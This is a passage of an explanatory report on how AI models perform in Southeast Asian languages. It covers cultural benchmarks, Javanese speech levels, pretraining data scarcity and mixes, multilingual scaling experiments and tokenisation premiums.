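On this evidence, the best models of 2026 understand all four languages well and know a good deal about everyday local life. Javanese is the only one of the Southeast Asian languages with a noticeable drop between the two parts. The questions written in each language have only two options, so a model that doesn't know the answer would still guess right about half the time. Seven wrong answers in Javanese therefore suggest that the model guessed on about 14 questions. With only 100 questions, though, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

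The effect of missing local knowledge is clearer in Malagasy, a distant relative of Indonesian. The best model scored 95% on the translated questions and 76% on those that Malagasy speakers wrote, nearly all of which were about local culture. But the questions vary in difficulty between languages, and not every low score is due to missing cultural knowledge. The best score in Sundanese was 70%, although only 6% of its questions were culturally specific.

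The best score also doesn't represent weaker models. Some closed models averaged over 90% on the questions written in each language, while Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open-weight model in the test, averaged 84.9%.

### Speech levels in Javanese

Multiple-choice questions can show that a model has learned a fact, but not that it can address someone's grandmother properly. In Javanese, this takes both linguistic and social knowledge, because a speaker has to judge the relationship and then choose words to match.

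Javanese has two basic styles: *ngoko*, for friends and family of the same age or younger, and *krama*, for elders, superiors and many strangers. Each also has a more respectful form, called *alus*. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sentence at all four levels. In ngoko it is *Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk*, which means that a woman called Srini is eating *pecel* (vegetables with peanut sauce) from a folded leaf. Two of the six words, the verb and the word for the plate, change with the level.

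| Level | "Eats" | "Its plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | *mangan* | *ajange* |
| Ngoko alus | *dhahar* | *ambenge* |
| Krama | *nedha* | *ajangipun* |
| Krama alus | *dhahar* | *ambengipun* |

The ending *-e* becomes *-ipun* when the speaker should be formal with the listener. The verb *dhahar* shows respect for Srini, who is eating. A speaker therefore has to consider both the listener and the person being discussed. Speakers don't use *dhahar* about themselves, because that would be showing themselves respect. The word for "I" also changes, from *aku* in ngoko to *kula* in krama. According to *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for 20 Indonesian languages, using the wrong level can sound rude or awkward.

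Farhansyah and colleagues collected 4,024 Javanese sentences, mostly from a dictionary of speech levels, and asked models to name the level of each. GPT-4o was right 53.5% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7%. A program that always answered "ngoko" would have scored 35%. GPT-4o recognised 91% of the ngoko sentences and 82% of the krama alus ones, but only 26% of the krama sentences and none of the ngoko alus ones. The researchers describe a bias towards ngoko and attribute it to the large share of ngoko in Javanese text collections. But GPT-4o also wrongly labelled many sentences krama alus, so it seems to have separated casual from polite speech and missed the levels between them.

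The words themselves give enough information to do much better. A simple program that looked up each word in a dictionary got 88% right, and a small model trained on the labelled sentences got 96%. It still got 93% right when no test sentence had the same meaning as one in its training data.

Models also had trouble choosing a level. Each model wrote one line for each speaker in 160 scenarios, such as a conversation between a student and a teacher, and the small trained model checked the levels. GPT-4o used the right level for 43% of the opening lines and 60% of the replies. No model got more than 49% of the opening lines right. Explaining the levels in the prompt made no consistent difference, which suggests that the models could not apply the rules even when given them.

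All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't show how well a newer model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash would do. Some users might also not want krama. According to *One Country, 700+ Languages*, not every Javanese speaker understands it, and fewer and fewer can use it. An assistant that answered everyone in krama would be hard for some users to follow, even though its words would be correct by the dictionary.

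### Politeness in Thai and Tagalog

Thai speakers usually make a sentence polite by ending it with a particle, *khrap* for men and *kha* for women. A man thanking a shopkeeper would normally say *khopkhun khrap*, where *khopkhun* means "thank you". A chatbot has to pick a particle for itself, which makes it sound male or female. When it drafts a message for someone else, it has to use the sender's particle. Thai also has several words for "eat", from the everyday *kin* to the formal *rapprathan*, with separate words for monks and royalty.

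The Rizal Day message should have used *po* and *kayo*, the respectful forms in Tagalog. "Have you eaten?" is *Kumain ka na ba?* to a friend and *Kumain na po ba kayo?* to a grandmother. The verb stays the same, so Tagalog speakers have fewer words to change than Javanese speakers do.

Because these markers are specific words, a program can look for them. Korean researchers used this approach in *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants. AI judges often confused two polite Korean verb endings, and their agreement with people on the form of politeness was 0.69. Agreement rose to 0.94 when the researchers added a program that checked the endings. A similar program could count missing *po* or mismatched *khrap* and *kha*, but it would need to know who was speaking to whom, since *po* would sound odd between close friends.

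### Tests of local culture

The most detailed test of Indonesian culture is IndoCulture (2024), with 2,429 questions written with local people from 11 provinces. Each question describes a situation and offers three ways to continue it, as in the one about the gift of cloth. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (Kartiyasa, Cao and Li, 2026) tested several open-weight models made for Southeast Asia on IndoCulture. Sailor2, with 20 billion parameters, got 75.4% right, and a version of SEA-LION v4 based on Qwen got 70.9%.

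They then used a search program to find the 20 best matches for each question among facts from 151 Indonesian social science journals, and added these to the question. Sailor2's score rose to 79.3% and SEA-LION's to 75.5%. The questions and their language had not changed, so the models must have lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Adding Indonesian Wikipedia to the journals gave the best result, 81.4%. It is unclear whether the remaining mistakes came from facts the search missed or from passages the models misused. Kartiyasa and colleagues did not test closed models.

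Permadi and colleagues made IndoCulture harder by removing the name of the province. For example, instead of reading "North Sumatra", a model has to work out which region is home to the Tor-tor dance and then choose the right cloth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the new questions. Native speakers reviewed a sample of 3,000 and found serious faults in 26%, including false statements and questions that gave away the answer. The 15,590 questions in the finished set were filtered further, but a cultural test written by a model alone would clearly contain many errors.

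*Kalahi* (2024) is a set of handwritten questions about Filipino culture, based on discussions with a middle-income family that spoke Tagalog and two groups of working professionals who spoke mainly English or a mix of Tagalog and English. All 17 people lived in Metro Manila and had spent most of their lives there. The test can therefore show whether an assistant suits people in the capital, but a farmer in Mindanao might expect different answers. *FilBench* also includes questions on local culture, to counter models' bias towards Western values.

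*Global PIQA* has the most recent Filipino scores. Of its 100 Tagalog questions, 98 are about local culture, and the best model got 97% right. As with Indonesian, the best models do well when they only have to recognise the right option.

### Do these tests reward stereotypes?

A common way to measure cultural relevance is to look for local references, but a model can score well by putting batik and rice paddies into every answer, even though an ordinary day for most Indonesians may involve neither. The human ratings of Javanese and Sundanese stories had this weakness because raters judged only whether a story contained relevant norms or symbols.

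Tests written by native speakers still have some of this problem. *Global PIQA* counted a question as culturally specific if it used words that are hard to translate, such as the names of dishes or local brands, or described holidays and folklore. When a set of questions wasn't specific enough, the organisers asked its writers to add such words. One organiser, a native English speaker, did most of the labelling from English translations, although questions that the writers had marked as culturally specific kept that label. The organisers acknowledge that the test may contain stereotypes. A question with one right answer is still harder to pass by adding local details than an open request for a story, because the model gets no credit for naming a dish unless it also knows how people prepare it.

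A better way to test open-ended writing is to have local people mark the errors. *JuICE* (2026) had three 2025 models write stories, ideas and practical advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Another model first corrected the grammar so that mechanical mistakes wouldn't dominate. Two native speakers and two AI judges then marked every passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. An error counted only if all the people checking it agreed.

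The researchers distinguish "thin" errors, such as a false fact or a spelling mistake, from "thick" ones, which take more familiarity with a place to notice. In one example, a story set in an Indonesian city mentions the pleasant scent of jasmine. Jasmine grows in Indonesia, so the story would score higher on a count of local references. But Indonesian readers associate the smell with funerals and ceremonies, so the description seems out of place to them. Thick errors also include leaving out details that local readers would consider essential. The method is therefore fairer than a simple count, because it penalises both misplaced symbols and too little local content.

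*JuICE* also offers another way to separate language from local knowledge, because the models wrote for Indonesians in both English and Indonesian.

| Answers written for | Language | Errors per answer | Share of errors that were thick |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 4.4 | 50% |
| Indonesia | English | 6.0 | 45% |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 8.2 | 38% |

Chatbots made 1.6 more errors per answer when writing in English for Indonesians than when writing for Americans, and switching to Indonesian added another 2.2. This suggests that both local knowledge and language contribute. The comparison between countries is less reliable, since Americans and Indonesians may differ in how readily they mark an error. The effect of language is more certain because Indonesians judged both the English and the Indonesian answers written for Indonesians.

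This method is expensive, and AI judges can't yet replace the readers. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found only 55% of the errors in *JuICE*, and more than half of the passages it marked were not confirmed errors. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had noticed themselves. Judges caught more of the thick errors when the researchers gave them definitions and examples of each kind. The study covers Indonesian but not Javanese, Thai or Tagalog, where a wrong speech level or a missing *po* would be an obvious error to mark.

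## How much do scarce text and the pretraining mix explain?

A base model learns both Indonesian grammar and local knowledge from text, such as that Indonesians associate jasmine with funerals, so a lack of text could explain weaknesses in both. Scarcity does explain a good deal, since quality within a single model tends to fall as the amount of text in a language falls. But it can't explain why one company's model writes good Minangkabau and another's does not, since both companies can download the same web pages. Some of that difference may come from the pretraining mix, which is each language's share of the training text, and some from how much learning Indonesian helps a model with Minangkabau.

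### Counting the text

Public collections of web text differ widely in how much of their content is English. Oepen and colleagues counted the tokens in four of them, using the tokeniser from Google's Gemma 3 models for each.

| Collection | English tokens | Tokens in all other languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FineWeb* (English) with *FineWeb2* | 17 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 78% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 13 trillion | 55% |
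| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 38% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 35% |

Duplicate pages account for some of the variation. The English *FineWeb* drops copies only within each snapshot of the web, while *FineWeb2* drops them across all snapshots. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear many times in English but only once in Indonesian. HPLT 3.0 makes a similar exception for English, Russian and Chinese. This means English's lead in unique text is smaller than the first two rows suggest, but its lead over any Southeast Asian language is still enormous.

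The next table shows each language's estimated share of the training text if a developer simply combined *FineWeb* and *FineWeb2*. The estimates are based on file sizes and probably overstate Thai's share, because Thai letters take more bytes to store.

| Language | Share of *FineWeb2* | Tokens in every million, with English included |
|---|---|---|
| English | not included | about 780,000 |
| Indonesian | 1.7% | about 3,800 |
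| Thai | 1.4% | 3,000 or fewer |
| Tagalog (as Filipino) | 0.04% | about 90 |
| Javanese | under 0.012% | under 30 |

Other languages of the region have just as little text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that the HPLT 2.0 dataset has 71 billion tokens of Dutch, but only 453 million of Burmese and fewer than 6 million of Pangasinan, a language of the northern Philippines.

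Developers reveal very little about their own mixes. OpenAI and Google have not published the language shares for GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Meta is a partial exception. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reports that only 8% of the tokens used to train Llama 3 were non-English. Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so about 1.2 trillion were non-English. If Meta had divided those tokens between languages in the same proportions as *FineWeb2*, Llama 3 would have been trained on about 21 billion tokens of Indonesian and fewer than 150 million of Javanese. Meta has not published the actual division, which may have favoured the languages it planned to support.

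### What filtering removes

All these figures describe the text left after many filters. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues started with 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages and ended with about 50 terabytes of compressed text and metadata, less than 1% of the original. Much of what they removed was page code, menus and duplicates, which aren't useful for training. But some of the filters work less well for small languages.

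After extracting the text, *FineWeb2* identifies its language with a program called GlotLID, which recognises some 1,880 languages from short sequences of letters and gives each guess a confidence score. The pipeline discards documents that score below a cut-off, which varies by language. For Swahili, the best results came from a cut-off that removed almost 65% of the documents. The pipeline then removes near-duplicates, followed by text that looks like gibberish or boilerplate. For example, a document must contain at least two of the language's most common words and must not be too repetitive.

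Javanese web pages are hard to identify because Indonesian, a related language with far more text online, uses the same alphabet. Suppose the web has 150 Indonesian pages for every Javanese one, which is roughly the ratio of their file sizes in *FineWeb2*, and a program mistakes 1% of the Indonesian pages for Javanese. For each real Javanese page, the program also labels one and a half Indonesian pages as Javanese, so 60% of the "Javanese" collection is in the wrong language. A program that is 99% accurate on a test with equal numbers of pages in each language can still produce a collection that is mostly Indonesian.

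According to the *FineWeb2* paper, text in a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of the text collected for a small language. In HPLT 3.0, native or fluent speakers who checked samples found that roughly 70% of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, because the language-labeling program had no label for Serbian in Latin letters. About a quarter of the "Asturian" documents were in another language, often Spanish. Neither paper gives a comparable figure for Javanese.

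*FineWeb2* filters out text in the wrong language by using lists of words that are common in one language but rare in others. For about a third of its languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. The pipeline dropped those documents unless the web address suggested the right language. This makes the remaining text purer but could also remove some genuine text. Many Javanese speakers mix Indonesian into their messages, and a filter like this would presumably remove some of that writing.

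The text that survives also covers few subjects. In 70% of the language-script combinations in *FineWeb2*, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In up to 25 of the languages in HPLT 3.0, biblical pages alone make up more than half. A model can learn grammar from a Bible translation, but such text has few examples of the kind of conversation that the *SEADialogues* prompts asked for, such as two friends chatting about childhood television. Token counts therefore overstate how much useful text a small language has.

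### What a repeated or borrowed token is worth

Developers can make up for scarce text by training the model on it several times or by adding text in other languages. To measure how much each method helps, Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on the MADLAD-400 collection, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Some models were trained on one language, some on two, and others on up to 420.

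They judged the models by their loss on text kept out of training. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. Their formula for it has three parts:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, because nobody can predict language perfectly. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of effective data. The researchers chose values for the other letters to fit the results. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of effective data increases.

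The effective data for Javanese would be the Javanese text, plus the text in a few other languages, each multiplied by a weight for how much it helps, plus all other text multiplied by one common weight. If Indonesian had a weight of 0.1, a billion tokens of it would count as 100 million tokens of Javanese.

Repeated text counts for less than new text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model reads D tokens of it in total, all D count in full as long as D is no larger than U. Beyond that point, the text counts as

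U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. Take one billion unique tokens, read four times, and an illustrative λ of 0.5. The exponent is −0.5 × 3, or −1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22. Subtracting that from 1 and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.55, so the four billion tokens count as about 2.55 billion. Ten readings would count as 2.98 billion, and no number of readings could take the total past 3 billion.

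In one set of experiments, Longpre and colleagues used UniMax, a sampling method that gives languages equal shares of the training tokens but limits how often it repeats text from a small one. English was an exception, with 5%. Indonesian, Thai and Filipino each received 1.42%. Swahili and Javanese had too little text for a full share, and received 0.719% and 0.112%. Swahili has 770 million unique tokens in the collection. If the same limit on repetition applied to both languages, Javanese has roughly 120 million, compared with 2.8 trillion for English.

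These models trained on a trillion tokens, so they would have gone through the Javanese text about nine times. With the illustrative λ of 0.5, those nine passes count as about 360 million tokens. The same models trained on about 14 billion tokens of Indonesian. At a weight of 0.1, which is invented for this example, the Indonesian would add the equivalent of 1.4 billion tokens of Javanese, about four times as much as the Javanese text itself contributes. For a language with this little text, text in related languages may matter more than its own.

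Longpre and colleagues' tests support counting other languages in the formula. They fit several versions of it, then used each to predict the loss in experiments they had left out of the fitting. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when guessing the average would have been more accurate.

| Text that the formula counts | Random sample of experiments | Largest models | New language mixes |
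|---|---|---|---|
| The language's own text | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Own text, plus all other text with one weight | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Own text, plus three languages with their own weights, plus the rest | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

So a language's own text alone predicts a multilingual model's loss only moderately well, and is useless for predicting the loss of the largest models. Predicting the effect of an unfamiliar mix also requires knowing which other languages are in it. But none of the eight languages behind these figures is from Southeast Asia. Loss also doesn't measure a native speaker's opinion of the output, and a small difference in loss could be invisible or very obvious to a reader.

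The experiments also suggest that scarce text, rather than any special difficulty of the language, holds back small languages. Longpre and colleagues trained separate models for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, and report that extra computing power brought similar gains in all six. Hindi and Swahili fell behind when their models had to train repeatedly on the same text. However, the fitted exponents for the six languages range from 0.26 to 0.64, so the gains may differ more than the paper's description implies.

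### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues measured how much training on one language helps a model learn another. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts and compared each with a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss, because only half of them would be in the target language. That result scores 0, while needing 63 billion tokens scores 0.5 and needing 105 billion scores −0.5.

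Most language pairs scored below zero. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, or about 94 billion and 100 billion tokens, respectively. Belonging to the same language family also helped, though less than sharing a script. A shared script probably matters because the two languages then have many tokens in common, including names and loanwords.

Negative scores don't mean that models for small languages should be trained on one language alone. Languages such as French and Russian had more than enough text for this test, so their models had little need for the second language that took up half of the training. Hindi has only 7.9 billion unique tokens in the collection, so the Hindi model had to go through the same text about five times, and Javanese has far less. There aren't 42 billion tokens of new Javanese text to train on, so a Javanese model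 that isn't also trained on Indonesian has to repeat the same Javanese pages yet again.

Indonesian and Malay are among the languages that helped each other most, along with Swedish and Norwegian, and Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. This is expected, since standard Indonesian is a form of Malay. But the researchers trained bilingual models only for combinations of ten languages, and Vietnamese was the only one from Southeast Asia. They estimated the scores for other pairs, including Indonesian and Malay, from how a multilingual model's loss changed after extra training on one language. The estimates were good when checked against known scores (R² of 0.85).

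English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, more than any other language, so similarity isn't the only factor. The benefit also often goes only one way. Two languages that share both a family and a script tend to help each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return.

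These results suggest that training on Indonesian, which has far more text, may help a model with Javanese and Tagalog, because both are related to Indonesian and usually written in Latin letters. Thai has its own script, and its close relative Lao has little text, so a model's Thai depends more on how much of the plentiful Thai text its developer included.

Borrowing from other languages also affects whether a developer should build on an existing model. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch on one language with training an existing multilingual model further on that language. The multilingual model stayed ahead until the new text reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Even Indonesian, with perhaps 85 billion tokens in *FineWeb2*, falls short of that range, and Javanese has far less text.

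### The cost of adding languages

Other languages in the training data help, but all the languages must share a model's fixed number of parameters. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality per language the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixes of 4 to 50 languages, with the same number of tokens for each language in a mix. The largest mix included all four Southeast Asian languages compared here.

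They added the number of languages, K, to the formula:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here L∞ is again the loss that can't be removed, and D is the number of tokens in the language being tested. The fitted value of φ is positive (0.11), so extra languages make a given number of parameters less effective. The fitted value of ψ is negative (−0.04), so extra languages make each language's own text slightly more effective. Going from 10 languages to 40 raises the second term by about 16% and lowers the third by about 5%. The curse is therefore real but mild, and the gain from other languages' text offsets part of it.

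The formula also gives the model size and amount of text a developer needs to add languages without making the old ones worse. Serving four times as many languages takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Because four times as many languages share that text, each needs only 2.74 / 4, or about 68%, of what it had before. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so it rises 3.8 times, almost in proportion to the number of languages.

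This is encouraging for a company with a large budget, but the formula assumes that every language has enough text for an equal share, and it ignores the effect of repeating text. If a model with 10 languages trains on 100 billion tokens per language, the version with 40 languages would still need 68 billion tokens of Javanese, several hundred times as much as MADLAD-400 seems to contain.

### Is the number of languages to blame?

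In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues argue that the number of languages matters less than model size and text quality. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, mostly on about 100 billion tokens.

The first experiments, which used 30 languages including Indonesian and Thai, tested whether a larger share of English makes a model worse in other languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the English share from nothing to 40% cut the Indonesian text from 4.0 to 2.4 billion tokens, but the average loss in the other languages hardly changed. The loss rose when the English share went above 40%. At 90% English, only 0.4 billion tokens of Indonesian remained.

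Foroutan and colleagues then held the non-English text at about 90 billion tokens and added more English. As English grew from 20% to 60% of the mix, Indonesian's share fell by half, from 3.2% to 1.6%, but the amount of Indonesian stayed the same. The average loss on the non-English languages did not get worse. A small percentage is therefore not a problem in itself if it represents enough tokens. This makes Llama 3's 8% look less worrying, although the experiment did not go beyond 60% English, and 8% of a huge total can still include very little Javanese.

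Another set of experiments raised the number of languages besides English from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40% of the text. When each language's share followed the amount of text in *FineWeb2*, models did about as well in the larger languages with 400 languages as with 25. English loss was 2.678 in both cases.

That result is less surprising given how little text most of the added languages received. In the model with 400 languages, those ranked 101st to 200th by size shared about 90 million tokens out of 100 billion. Javanese isn't among the 80 largest languages in *FineWeb2*, so it would be in or near this group. Such small amounts of text can't do much harm to the model's German or teach it much Javanese.

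The alternative is to give small languages more than their natural share. Foroutan and colleagues did this with temperature sampling, which raises the amount of text in each language to the power of 1/3.3 before calculating the shares. The languages ranked 101st to 200th then shared 9 billion tokens, 100 times as many as before. *FineWeb2* has about 44 times as much Indonesian as Filipino, and this method would reduce the ratio to about 3 to 1.

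This time, adding languages did worsen the model's performance. Going from 25 to 400 languages raised the loss by up to 0.1 for the larger non-English languages and from 2.675 to 2.707 for English. Foroutan and colleagues blame noisy text in the small languages, which now appears much more often in training. But the larger languages also got fewer tokens. When the researchers kept those token counts fixed while adding languages, the loss still rose, but by less. Noise is a plausible explanation for the remaining increase, given how much text in small collections is in the wrong language, but limited model capacity would also explain it. Comparing clean and noisy text in the same languages would help separate the two explanations.

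The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the number of languages has a modest effect and that the model's capacity matters. Longpre and colleagues gave all languages equal shares of the training data, so each added language got as much as the others. Foroutan and colleagues found no harm when new languages took very little of the data, and some harm when they took more. Developers therefore mainly have to decide how many tokens to shift from large languages to small ones. Foroutan and colleagues report averages for groups of languages, so their study doesn't show how much Javanese would gain from such a shift.

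They also tested whether a related language helps most, using Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic. English and Russian helped about equally when either made up no more than half of the mix. At 60% or more, which left little text in the other languages, Russian helped slightly more. A combination of English and Russian worked best. If the same holds in Indonesia, a model with very little Javanese text would learn most from a mix of English and Indonesian. Changing the order in which the languages appeared in training made no lasting difference to the model's performance in languages other than English.

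Foroutan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than the leading ones and that they did not study post-training. Competition between languages should be less of a problem in larger models. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, pairs of languages that interfered with each other in small models interfered much less in large ones.

### Does official support predict the ratings?

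The *SEADialogues* ratings offer a small test of whether a developer's choice of languages matters. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Cohere, a Canadian company, lists 23 for Aya Expanse, including Indonesian and Vietnamese but not Thai, Javanese, Minangkabau or Tagalog. Of the four languages that people graded, each model supports a different one, and neither supports the other two.

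| Language | Aya Expanse 8B: supported? | Aya's fluency | Llama 3.1 8B: supported? | Llama's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Yes | 2.75 | No | 2.83 |
| Thai | No | 1.70 | Yes | 1.98 |
| Javanese | No | 1.09 | No | 1.04 |
| Minangkabau | No | 1.48 | No | 1.50 |

The two models are the same size, and the same graders scored both in each language. In Thai, Llama did better, as its list of supported languages would predict, and its lead was even larger for cultural relevance. In Javanese and Minangkabau, which neither model supports, their fluency scores were almost identical. In Indonesian, the lists would predict a win for Aya. It scored clearly higher for naturalness but slightly lower for fluency, by a margin small enough to be chance. Perhaps both models were trained on enough Indonesian text to get the grammar right, but only Aya was trained to answer in it.

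So official support is a fairly good guide to which of these two models is better in a given language, but a poor one to how good that model is. Meta doesn't officially support Indonesian, yet Llama scored 2.83 in it, close to Gemini's 2.92. In Thai, which Meta does support, Llama was further behind, with 1.98 to Gemini's 2.30. Indonesian has more text, and a model can also draw on what it learns from other languages in Latin letters, so it may learn Indonesian well without special effort from its developer. Thai gets less of that help, which would also explain why Aya did so badly in it.

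Two models can perform differently in a language that neither officially supports. For example, neither Aya nor Llama supports Tagalog, but the main AI judge, whose low scores are fairly believable, rated Aya's Tagalog well below Llama's.

A list of supported languages also doesn't show what was in the pretraining mix. Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 on more languages than the eight the model supports, and describes those eight as the ones that met its standards for safety and helpfulness. Support therefore depends on instruction tuning and testing as well as pretraining text. The ratings cover only two models and four languages, so they can't separate these causes.

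### Good writing from little public text

Closed models provide the strongest evidence that scarce text is not the full explanation. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote fluent Javanese in *SEADialogues*, while the two small open-weight models did not. Hakimov and colleagues found that closed models stayed ahead in the dialogue games even in languages with about a ten-thousandth as much public text as the largest languages. Closed models also differ from one another, even though the same amount of Acehnese is on the public web for Google as for Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote good sentences in Acehnese, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got almost the lowest possible ratings.

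One possible reason is that some companies have text that isn't in the public collections, such as scanned books or licensed newspapers. *FineWeb2* also counts only the text that its own filters keep, so a company with a better program for recognising Javanese might recover web pages that others discard. Developers can also machine-translate as much English or Indonesian text into Javanese as they want, though the translations may not be good.

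Repetition alone can't account for much. With the illustrative λ of 0.5, repeating a text can at most triple its value, so 120 million tokens of Javanese would be worth at most 360 million, which is still very little.

Larger models are probably better at small languages, because they have more capacity and less interference between languages. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote much more fluent Javanese than the small version, although the larger model had an easier task. The same pretraining mix might therefore produce good Javanese in a very large model and poor Javanese in a small one. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the models behind their chatbots, so outsiders can't check whether the largest are also the best at small languages.

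Training on Indonesian text could also help a large model with related languages, but the results for Minangkabau show that this help is limited. Minangkabau is closely related to Indonesian, so it should benefit at least as much as Javanese does, yet GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were far lower in Minangkabau. Different people graded the two languages, but strict grading can't explain the whole drop, because the Minangkabau graders gave Gemini much higher marks. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o mini was trained on much less Minangkabau text than Javanese. Even a good closed model seems to need a certain amount of text in the language itself.

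Scarcity therefore explains one model's strengths and weaknesses better than it explains the differences between models. The average ratings of the three 2026 models were lower for languages with less text. But nobody could have predicted from the amount of public text that Gemini would write Acehnese so much better than Claude Haiku. That would require knowing how many tokens of Acehnese each model was trained on, and neither company has published the number.

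## How much does tokenisation explain?

Even if companies published their counts of Acehnese tokens, the figures would be hard to compare, because one tokeniser may cut a sentence into 20 tokens and another may cut it into 50. This also matters to users, because a language that takes more tokens costs more to process and less of it fits into a single request. Both effects are easy to measure, but it is much harder to find out whether a model also writes a language worse because its tokeniser cuts the words into small pieces.

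### How a tokeniser learns its tokens

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress files. Computers store text as bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values, so a tokeniser that starts with one token for each value can represent any text. It then finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and merges that pair into a new token throughout the sample. It repeats this process until it has as many tokens as the developer wants.

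Suppose the sample consists of the Indonesian words *makan* ("eat"), *makanan* ("food"), *minum* ("drink") and *minuman* ("a drink"). An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, so the tokeniser starts with single letters. The most common pair is *a* followed by *n*, which occurs four times. The tokeniser merges this pair into the token *an*, so *makanan* becomes *m-a-k-an-an*. Indonesian has a suffix *-an*, but the tokeniser merged the letters only because the pair was the most common. With a larger sample and more merges, a common word such as *makan* would become a single token, while a rare word would stay in pieces. The tokeniser splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them.

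All languages share a tokeniser's vocabulary, so giving some languages more of it leaves less for the others. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) trained a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, the same size as that of o200k, which OpenAI's current models use. Their tokeniser needed more tokens than o200k in 44 of 204 languages, so they tripled the training text for those 44 and trained it again. The new version needed fewer tokens than o200k in 33 of the 44, but it now needed more in 8 other languages, including Korean and Greek. It also needed slightly more tokens for English. A version with a vocabulary of 524,288 tokens needed fewer tokens than o200k in every language except German, but a larger vocabulary makes a model larger, because the model needs parameters for every token.

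### Fertility, bytes and premiums

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports that the o200k tokeniser has a fertility of 1.23 in English and 2.32 in Nepali. Fertility is a poor way to compare languages because some need fewer words to express the same thing. Thai also has no spaces between words, so someone must decide where each word ends before calculating its fertility.

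The tokenisation premium avoids both problems by comparing translations of the same sentences. It is the number of tokens the sentences take in a language divided by the number they take in English. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) measured premiums on 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of translations into about 200 languages. The premium for Nepali with o200k was 1.61, although Nepali's fertility is almost 1.9 times that of English.

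Byte length affects the premium because byte-pair encoding starts from bytes. The word for "here" is *dito* in Tagalog, *di sini* in Indonesian and *ing kene* in Javanese, which take 4, 7 and 8 bytes. The Thai word, ที่นี่, takes 18 because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, treats it as six characters, and each takes three bytes. A tokeniser therefore has to use some of its merges just to rebuild single Thai characters. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, point out that a model limited to a fixed number of bytes or tokens receives less content in languages like Thai.

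### What a premium costs

If a language has a premium of *p* and the price per token stays the same, text costs *p* times as much to process as in English. The context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, holds only 1/*p* as much text.

Chaudhary found that Llama 3's tokeniser has a premium of 2.19 in Thai, so a product manual that takes 40,000 tokens in English would take about 87,600 in Thai. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, having a model read the manual would cost 4 cents in English and 8.8 cents in Thai. A context window of 128,000 tokens fits three such manuals in English but only one in Thai. Thai answers also take longer, because a model writes one token at a time.

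A premium also makes training more expensive, but estimates of how much vary. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, calculate that twice as many tokens means four times the training cost, which is probably too high. One part of a language model compares every token with the others in the same passage, so it does four times the work when the passage is twice as long. But developers usually train on passages with a fixed number of tokens, so twice as many tokens means twice as many passages and roughly twice the cost.

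### When vowels don't count as letters

Before any merging, a program called a pre-tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, and no token can cross from one chunk into the next. In English it mostly cuts at spaces, so "of the" can't become a single token. Many pre-tokenisers use a pattern that goes back to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. This works for English, but Unicode classes Thai tone marks, and the vowels that go above or below a consonant, as marks, not letters.

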